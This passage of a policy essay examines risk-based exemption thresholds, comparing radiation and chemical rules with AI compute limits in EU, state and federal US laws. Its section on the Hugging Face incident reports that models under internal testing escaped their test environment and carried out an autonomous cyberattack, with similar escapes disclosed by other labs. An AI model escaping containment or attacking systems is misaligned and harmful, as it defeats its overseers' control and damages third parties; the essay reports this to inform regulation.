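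The public also had to trust the NRC to choose the number, and many people did not. Cochran accused it of understating the risk by counting only fatal cancers and by assuming that radiation does less harm when received slowly. He thought the true figure for all cancers was two to three times higher than the NRC's estimate for fatal ones. He also objected that the commission left doses below 0.1 millirem a year out of the collective total, although they carried a risk under its own model. In his example, a radioactive gas that spread across the northern hemisphere could kill 200 people a year without adding anything to the official total.

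Public meetings did not help. Greenpeace Action (1990) complained that security staff at a meeting in Atlanta had behaved in a "threatening" way. The distrust has continued since the policy ended. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (2020), a group that supports government whistleblowers, opposed another NRC plan to loosen the rules for disposing of low-level waste. The Committee to Bridge the Gap's *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026) makes similar complaints about this year's radiation proposal, and also objects to its removal of a 500-millirem cap on special dose limits for the public.

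These grounds for refusal call for different remedies. Congress could supply legal authority with one sentence, much as it did for pesticides. The FDA needed that authority rather than better risk estimates, since the court accepted the estimates it had. The NRC would have struggled to track radioactive material in consumer products such as frying pans even with a clearer statute.

### What the refusals cost, and whom they protected

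Defenders of these exemptions can fairly ask how many people they would have harmed. An upper estimate for the dyes and pesticides comes from assuming that all of the roughly 250 million Americans alive around 1990 faced the worst-case risk throughout a 70-year life. For Red No. 19:

250,000,000 people ÷ 9,000,000 ÷ 70 years = 0.4 cancers per year

| Refused exemption | Highest lifetime risk | Most cancers expected per year |
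|---|---|---|
| Orange No. 17 | 1 in 19 billion | 0.0002 |
| Red No. 19 | 1 in 9 million | 0.4 |
| One pesticide at EPA's usual line | 1 in a million | 3.6 |
| Red No. 3 | None known in people | None known |
| One practice at the NRC's limits | 1 in 2,900 (fatal) | 0.5 (fatal) |

The orange dye would almost certainly have harmed nobody, since the estimate amounts to about one cancer every 5,000 years. The figures for Red No. 19 and the pesticides are probably far too high, because few people would have had the worst-case exposure and the estimates were already cautious. In these cases the refusals probably mainly led companies to switch ingredients, perhaps sometimes to worse ones.

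The NRC's policy is harder to defend on these numbers. It would have let the average member of the most exposed group face a lifetime risk 350 times the FDA's one-in-a-million level. Under the linear model, which the NRC accepted when it wrote the policy, a few dozen practices near the collective limit would have caused a dozen or more deaths a year, although nobody could have identified the victims among all the other cancer deaths.

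The commission's best argument was that the money could save more lives elsewhere. At the NRC's current figure of $5,200 per person-rem, preventing 1,000 person-rem a year would be worth $5.2 million annually. Controls that cost more than that would be a poor use of money, but cheaper ones could be worthwhile, and the policy would no longer have required anyone to look for them. Curtiss's limit of 100 person-rem would have reduced the amount at stake to $520,000. He was also unconvinced that using local landfills would be safer because truck drivers would no longer have to haul slightly radioactive waste across the country, saying he had heard only anecdotes to support the claim.

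The older exemptions stayed in force after the policy was refused, and some were worse. Gas lantern mantles, which contained radioactive thorium, gave the public about 8,600 person-rem a year, more than eight times the limit that people had objected to in the policy. In the 1990 policy, the NRC had promised to check all existing exemptions against the new criteria. It eventually published a review of exempt products in 2001.

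## Which AI development the law now leaves without special controls

The NRC published the doses it proposed to ignore and the number of cancers it expected from them, and its opponents used those figures against it. Legislators who exempt AI development have mostly published no such figures. They set their limits by use, training compute or company size, so readers can learn how they viewed the risk below a limit only from the purpose they gave for it.

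### Uses the European Union leaves alone

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, and it requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The European Commission calls everything else "minimal risk", gives spam filters and video games as examples, and says that most AI systems in use fall into this category.

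The Act has no test for minimal risk. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but gives no number for either. A system counts as minimal-risk if its use is not on the Act's lists, and nobody has to assess it first. EFSA, by contrast, does not apply its threshold for chemicals to unfamiliar kinds of substance. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only in areas the list already covers, such as employment and policing.

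Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use is on the high-risk list, provided they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or tidying up work that a person has already finished. Software that files job applications by date would probably qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not. A system that profiles individuals can never use the exemption. Developers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, a decision the FDA refused to leave to packaging companies in 1995. The 2024 text did, however, require developers to write down their reasons and register the system.

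The high-risk list has little force for now. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission had asked for a delay because technical standards were not ready, a reason unrelated to how dangerous the systems are.

The Act also excludes models and systems built solely for scientific research, along with research and testing before a product goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. This exclusion appears to have no upper limit on compute, which makes sense for software that can only hurt people once they use it, but less sense for a model that could break out of a test. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had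 led an American congressman to seek rules on containing models.

Free and open-source systems are also exempt, unless their use is banned, high-risk or subject to the disclosure rules. Developers of open general-purpose models can skip some technical documentation but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for this exemption, which are that open models contribute to research and innovation and that their developers already disclose a lot about them. The reasons do not include a claim that open models are less dangerous, and the most powerful open models do not get the exemption from documentation.

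### Europe's two compute lines

General-purpose models have their own rules in the EU, with two compute lines. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data:

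6 × 1 billion parameters × 17 trillion tokens ≈ 10^23 FLOP

The result is an estimate of how large a model is, and harm doesn't enter into it.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the EU counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards the total, whereas most estimates of training compute include only the main run. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU's code of practice also eases some duties for models similar to ones already judged safe.

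The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In December 2023 the Commission explained that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood well enough what models above it could do. That is a good reason to examine those models, but it provides no information about the models below the threshold.

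### Where the American line came from

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* calls President Biden's executive order of October 2023 the "first living example of a compute threshold". The order required developers to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own.

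The order gave no derivation for either threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that the largest training run of 2023, for Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The general threshold was about twice that, so it would cover the next generation of models but no existing ones.

The biological threshold had merit because it allowed for the possibility that a computing operation is more dangerous when used to train a model on viral genomes than on web pages, much as the IAEA sets different limits for cobalt-60 and tritium. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and later American laws kept the 10^26 threshold but not the lower biological one. These laws apply to "foundation models", which developers train on broad data for general use. They would not cover a model trained only on viruses, however much compute it took, even though they are partly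 about biological weapons.

California's legislature had meanwhile passed a bill, SB 1047, that also used a compute threshold of 10^26. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version exempted developers in two cases. A developer was exempt if its model was below the threshold and was not expected to match what a model at the threshold could do in 2024. It was also exempt if it determined that its model could not cause massive harm and sent its reasoning to a new state office, so the state would have had a record of why a large model was exempt.

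Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill in September 2024, objecting in part that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones or more so. A year later he signed a law that uses the same compute threshold and does not require anyone to assess models below it.

### The state laws

That law, SB 53, counts the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other material changes, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Every developer that uses more than 10^26 operations on a model must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

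The initial 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. A fall in chip prices alone could therefore have exempted a model. But the bill also covered models made by *distillation*, which means training a model to imitate a more powerful one, so it could apply to models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations if they were distilled from one above that threshold.

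New York enacted the law in December 2025 and then overhauled it to resemble California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely mirrors the other two laws. SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. The audits are its main addition. New York had planned similar audits but dropped them after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

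The states have in effect settled on one exemption. The three laws share their scope and definitions, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Developers therefore have only one threshold to track, but if 10^26 is the wrong number, all three states have made the same mistake.

### The federal dispute

In June, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, proposed a lower threshold. Its Advanced AI Framework would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company says it based these criteria on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". It wants a government agency to review them every year, and it expects that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as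 dangerous models get cheaper to train.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued on 30 November that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones.

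He is right that a well-funded start-up can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the run costs about $8 million, or perhaps $20 million given that chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

But Anthropic's June framework would still exempt that start-up, because it has neither $500 million in AI revenue nor $1 billion to spend on research. The objection is stronger for start-ups that grow quickly. The Information (2026) reported in September that Cognition, which sells AI applications, had annualized revenue of about $900 million. A company like that exceeds the revenue threshold, so the compute threshold alone would determine whether the rules apply to it. More companies will be in this position as AI revenues rise, which is presumably what Sacks meant by "eventually". However, a firm with $900 million in revenue may not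 need protection from the cost of safety tests.

His figure of 10^27 also needs some caution. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most such figures are outside estimates.

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, uses 10^26. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

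- Every developer above 10^26 must publish reports on its models and report serious incidents.
- A *large* developer must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor each year and register with the government. It qualifies if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also let a licensed outside body assess whether its precautions are adequate.

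A company has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a powerful model before selling anything would stay in the lowest tier, which requires no framework or audit. Anthropic's version would cover the same laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion of that in one year, because meeting either test is enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also sets out how a new Commerce Department official should revise the limits. The revised limits should cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. This is the most explicitly risk-based instruction in any of these American laws and bills. But the bill only allows the official to raise the limits, even though better algorithms would be a reason to lower them, because they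 let developers build an equally capable model with less compute.

States could do little to correct the mistake. The bill stops them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It is unclear whether a state could still regulate a model trained with just under 10^26 operations. The NRC faced a similar problem in 1990 when it opposed state bans on exempted waste.

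Anthropic's draft would also override the state laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves and for giving the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

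The Trump administration has a system for reviewing models, which follows an executive order from June 2026. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had not published the framework as of 13 October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. In September the White House evaded senators' questions about the framework. A developer can't rely on an exemption whose limit is secret, and nobody outside the government can judge whether the limit is sound.

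The table shows where the proposals and laws stood in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Compute limit | Test of company size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | None | In force |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue a year for the fullest duties | Enacted; Illinois's law starts in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Two higher tiers, by revenue and spending | Not passed |
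| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research a year | Proposal |

None of the federal bills looked close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) still described federal legislation as largely stalled. Democrats, who have shown more interest in AI rules, take control of both chambers in January, but pending bills lapse then and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

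### How many models each line catches

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning estimated how many publicly available models were above each line, and forecast the number by the end of 2028. They expected the total computing power available for AI to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

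| Limit | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These figures are more than a year and a half old, and they don't directly show how many models are regulated. For example, they include models released only in China and leave out companies that modify somebody else's model. The underlying database lists only notable models, so it misses others, especially small ones. The American laws also put their heaviest duties on large companies, several of which have more than one model above the threshold.

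Still, the forecast supports part of what Sacks said. A threshold that covered two models in 2025 could cover about 80 within four years under the same law. Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, which a regulator with a small staff could manage much more easily.

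### "Not at the frontier" and "harmless"

A limit that moves with the largest training run can exempt a model whose capabilities haven't changed. Suppose the limit is a tenth of the largest run so far. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, the limit is 10^26, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 is above it. If another company then completes a run of 10^28, the limit rises to 10^27 and the first model becomes exempt, even if it can still help someone make a weapon.

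A reasonable argument for leaving an older model without special controls is that people who want to misuse AI will usually prefer the best model available, so an older one adds little danger once better ones exist. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds that controls on the frontier can buy time to develop defences before dangerous capabilities spread. By the time the older model becomes exempt, hospitals may have patched their software and laboratories may screen orders for dangerous DNA. But the argument depends on those defences being in place. And if developers guard the newest models well, a criminal may get more help from an unguarded older one.

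California's legislators wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the law's definition so that it keeps covering models at the frontier. Obernolte likewise said that the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

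Focusing on the frontier can be a sensible use of a limited budget. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* defends compute thresholds partly because they spare small companies, universities and individual researchers, and treats a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer study. On that view, a model below the threshold is one that nobody has chosen to study yet. Most of these models are surely harmless, but no one has made that finding about them. New training methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability (Cravath, 2026).

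Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that rules for frontier AI should depend on the company rather than the model, using measures such as yearly spending on AI research or compute. Companies would find it hard to evade such rules by training a slightly smaller model, and much of what regulators want to inspect, such as security and internal procedures, belongs to the company. But exempting companies with small budgets would rest even less on a finding about risk than exempting small models does.

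Two proposals came closer to naming a class of safe models. Anthropic's framework refers to what it takes to train a dangerous model, but its section on scope includes no calculation and no level of risk. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed model legislation in 2024 that defined a class of "low-concern" systems. Zvi's *RTFB* quotes the definition, which covers systems with no capabilities likely to pose major security risks. The bill would at first have deemed any system below 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the line that California adopted, to be low-concern without requiring the developer to show anything.

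Unlike an agency under *Alabama Power*, a legislature doesn't have to prove that what it exempts is trivial. So the lack of a risk calculation doesn't make these laws legally defective. But it matters when someone later treats the exemption as evidence of safety, for instance by telling customers that a model is too small to need regulation.

The threshold also affects what legislators can learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can improve later policy. But the evidence will come from developers above the threshold. If a model at 10^25 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, California might never learn of it through its reporting system, and the state would have no reason to think its threshold was too high. EPA had at least received an application for every PFAS it exempted.

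### Harm floors

The American laws and bills contain one threshold based on harm. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same definition. It leaves out harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

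California's law uses these numbers to determine which dangers a developer has to plan for and report. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would use them to limit when the government could block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on this scale.

The harm thresholds have changed with little explanation. SB 1047 used $500 million for some kinds of damage, and *Thoughts on SB 1047* considered the bill's bar for massive harm somewhat too low. New York's 2025 version required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The death and dollar figures in the current floor are at least roughly consistent with each other. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, so preventing 50 deaths would be worth about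 $650 million.

A harm floor is a size without a probability. Take two models that could each cause an accident with 50 deaths, one with a chance of one in a hundred a year and the other with a chance of one in a million:

50 deaths × 1/100 per year = 0.5 deaths per year

50 deaths × 1/1,000,000 per year = 0.00005 deaths per year

The expected harm differs by a factor of 10,000, but the accidents are the same size, so their treatment under California's law depends on whether the risk is "foreseeable and material". The law attaches no number to those words. A cautious developer might plan for both accidents, while another might decide that even a one-in-a-hundred risk was not material, and it would be hard to prove that developer wrong.

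Britain's HSE also uses 50 deaths in its test for major industrial sites, but pairs it with a frequency of one in 5,000 a year. HSE could include a frequency because engineers have records of leaking tanks and failed valves. AI developers have little comparable experience, so a law that copied HSE's figure today would require an estimate they could not support. Leaving out the probability may be more honest, but the floor then does not define how much risk is acceptable.

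The FRONTIER Act does include probability later, for very large developers. Outside assessors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test is much closer to the IAEA's second ground for exemption, where control would achieve too little to justify it, than to a finding that the risk is trivial. A model with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a disaster could pass if its expected benefits were large enough.

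The floor also applies only to models above the compute threshold. A developer that expected its model to kill 10,000 people would have no duty to report this under SB 53 if it had trained the model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary law, including criminal law and liability for the deaths, would still apply, but mostly after people had died.

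## Why a fixed compute limit stops tracking risk

Most of California's rules on catastrophic risk apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so they protect people only as well as training compute predicts danger. Compute was a rough guide when the US government first chose that threshold in 2023, and it has become a worse one because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

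### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended compute limits on mainly practical grounds. A regulator needs a measure it can apply early and cheaply. Before training begins, a developer can estimate training compute from model size and the amount of data, and must do so anyway to plan its budget. Others can check the total later from the number of chips and how long they ran. The company that rents out the chips can confirm those figures without seeing the model or its training data.

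A compute limit is also hard to cheat on. A developer might adjust a model's score on a particular test without changing much else, but if it trains the same design with less compute, it gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 cost $7 million, so a limit in that range spares universities and most start-ups.

The connection to danger runs through three correlations. More compute lowers a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, because people can misuse them for worse purposes and rely on them for more important work. Heim and Koessler conceded that none of these correlations is perfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The errors also compound. Suppose that each correlation is 0.8 and that each quantity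 depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

In that case, compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, since nobody has good data on how risk varies with capability.

Heim and Koessler therefore wanted to use compute only as a first filter. Models above the limit would go through capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and a risk assessment. The results would determine which safeguards the developer needed. Regulators could require a few precautions in the meantime and drop them if they proved unnecessary.

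This design works well for harmless models above the limit, which evaluations will clear with some delay and expense, but it does nothing about dangerous models below the limit, because nobody has to evaluate them. The defence therefore depends on the excluded models being, in Heim and Koessler's words, "highly unlikely to pose risks of large-scale societal harm". They expected better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk, and they wanted regulators to update the limit as that happened.

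### Frontier models below the limit

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that these included some "that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less", and points to McCandlish's clarification that the totals include the training that follows the main run.

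The clarification matters because California also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. These Claude models therefore seem to be below the legal limit, even though legislators chose it to cover the most advanced models.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov said that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. If they did, Anthropic still has duties under California's law, but only because of a few large models.

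In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, well above California's limit. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov considered what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that, which would be below the limit.

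Errors this large weaken both Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models and Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models will exceed 10^26, because both probably rely on outside estimates.

McCandlish argued that a limit of 10^26 FLOPs by itself can miss capable models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law. McCandlish expected Anthropic's proposed limit of 10^25 to affect the company more than most other developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it cannot see their figures. This makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as a way to burden competitors.

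He also blamed reliance on the 10^26 limit for leaving an incident earlier in the year outside the rules.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that two models it had been testing internally had escaped from the test environment, reached the open internet and carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI later acknowledged that it had seen models escaping in late May and had let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

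The attack came from models that were still in testing. Many AI rules take effect when a developer releases a model, on the assumption that the model can do little harm before then. But a company's unreleased models may be its most capable, and it may test them before it has finished building their safeguards. Compute has an advantage here because, before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much it will use, so a legislature could impose duties from that point. A measure such as the number of users would not allow this, since it is zero until release.

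California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish attributes this to the compute limit, but the definition of a reportable incident could also be the reason. California defines such incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and a break-in at a software company may involve none of these.

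The two explanations call for different remedies. OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That change would not help if the model had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and lowering the limit to 10^25 would not help if the law still did not cover this kind of harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047. But that bill had the same compute limit, so it could have covered the incident only if the models exceeded it.

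Europe's limit is ten times lower, but its rules were also unclear. In August, Constantin reported that they might not cover the model OpenAI blamed. In October, Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that developers might not have to report future ones.

In November, California published recommendations that go well beyond OpenAI's request. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, broader incident reporting, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. It also calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". If legislators took "all" literally, the standards would apply to every developer, regardless of how much compute it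 used.

### How fast the limit decays

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, which means that a developer needs a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability. For a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement becomes:

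After one year: 10^26 ÷ 6 = 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

After two years: 10^26 ÷ 36 = 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer could then build an equally capable model far below California's limit. Lowering the limit to 10^25 would help for a while, but not for long:

log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months

If Congress took 15 months to agree on the lower limit, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would by then be as capable as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP was when the debate began.

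The 10^26 limit dates from October 2023, a little over three years before Anthropic's disclosure. At a sixfold annual improvement, about 4 × 10^23 FLOP would now match what 10^26 could achieve then.

The rate is very uncertain, however. In 2024, Ho and another group of researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold improvement a year. The table gives the results for several rates, including a tenfold rate because McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

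| Compute needed for the same capability | After one year | After two years | Time gained by a tenfold cut in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| Halves every 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| Falls sixfold a year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Falls tenfold a year | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

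These rates are based on tests that mostly measure general skill, not dangerous capabilities in particular. A model's ability to attack computer networks, for example, could improve faster or slower than its average score. Improvements found in very large runs may also work less well in small ones, so extending the calculation over many years would be unwise. Still, even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed falls by more than two thirds in two years.

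Cheaper hardware makes the problem worse. Heim and Koessler cited an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 8.3 each year. A model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $8.4 million a year later and $1 million after two years. By then, many of the small developers that the limit was meant to spare could afford to train it.

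### What the total leaves out

Some ways of improving a model add little or nothing to its training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute. But they cited research showing that improvements made after the main run could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Suppose a model's main run uses 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuning adds 1 percent. California counts both, for a total of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, but at those rates the model could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have since begun to use far more compute for reinforcement learning, so the total now reflects some of these improvements better than others.

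Developers and customers can also use more compute when they run a model, which doesn't change the training total. A model that has an hour to work on a problem can try more approaches and check more of its answers than one that has a minute. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the usual caps on this compute in evaluations changes how capable an agent appears, how difficult the tasks it can solve are, and how fast the frontier seems to be moving. The institute's earlier results, published in March 2026, suggested that modest caps understate what models can do in cybersecurity.

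Another omission concerns distillation. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens written by a model with 500 billion parameters. Training again takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while generating text takes about two:

Training the small model: 6 × 20 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Generating the text: 2 × 500 billion × 10 trillion = 10^25 FLOP

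The EU counts both steps, so its total would be about 1.1 × 10^25, just above its limit for systemic risk. California apparently counts only the first, which leaves 1.2 × 10^24, about a hundredth of its limit. Neither total includes the compute used to train the large model. The small model will usually be worse than the large one, but it may be much better than you would expect from its own training compute.

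The operations that a compute limit counts also vary in how long they take. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and Nesov noted that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster in the 8-bit format. A run of 10^26 operations could therefore take more than four times as long in 16-bit as in 8-bit on the same chips. California's law does not distinguish between the formats, which ties the limit less closely to the developer's budget.

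### Small models for biology

Heim and Koessler acknowledged that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and left these partly to other regulations. Biology is the most worrying case. Data on proteins and genomes covers a much narrower subject than the whole web does, so a developer can get very good results with a smaller model. In 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model that designs proteins, with about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's limit. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win its creators a Nobel Prize, used roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/30,000 of the limit.

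AlphaFold 2 and ESM3 are valuable for medicine, and their compute totals are not evidence that they are dangerous. But a dangerous specialised model could use just as little compute. A general limit low enough to cover AlphaFold 2 would also cover many harmless language models. Even President Biden's separate limit of 10^23 operations for biological models would have covered ESM3 but missed AlphaFold 2.

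Training data is probably a better guide to risk than compute. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses deserves a closer look whatever its size, much as toxicologists assess a nitrosamine individually even when very little of it is present. The developers of Evo 2, a large DNA model released in 2025, chose to leave viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. A legislature could list certain kinds of data that would disqualify any model trained on them from an exemption for small models.

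There is a reasonable case against treating specialised models too harshly. A specialist tool answers narrow questions, and its user may need years of training and a laboratory to use the answers, while a general-purpose model can help people who have neither. Heim and Koessler stressed that risk depends on capability and on other factors, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can respond. This is a reason to examine a specialised model before restricting it, but measuring its compute does not help with that.

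### Lowering the limit or abandoning it

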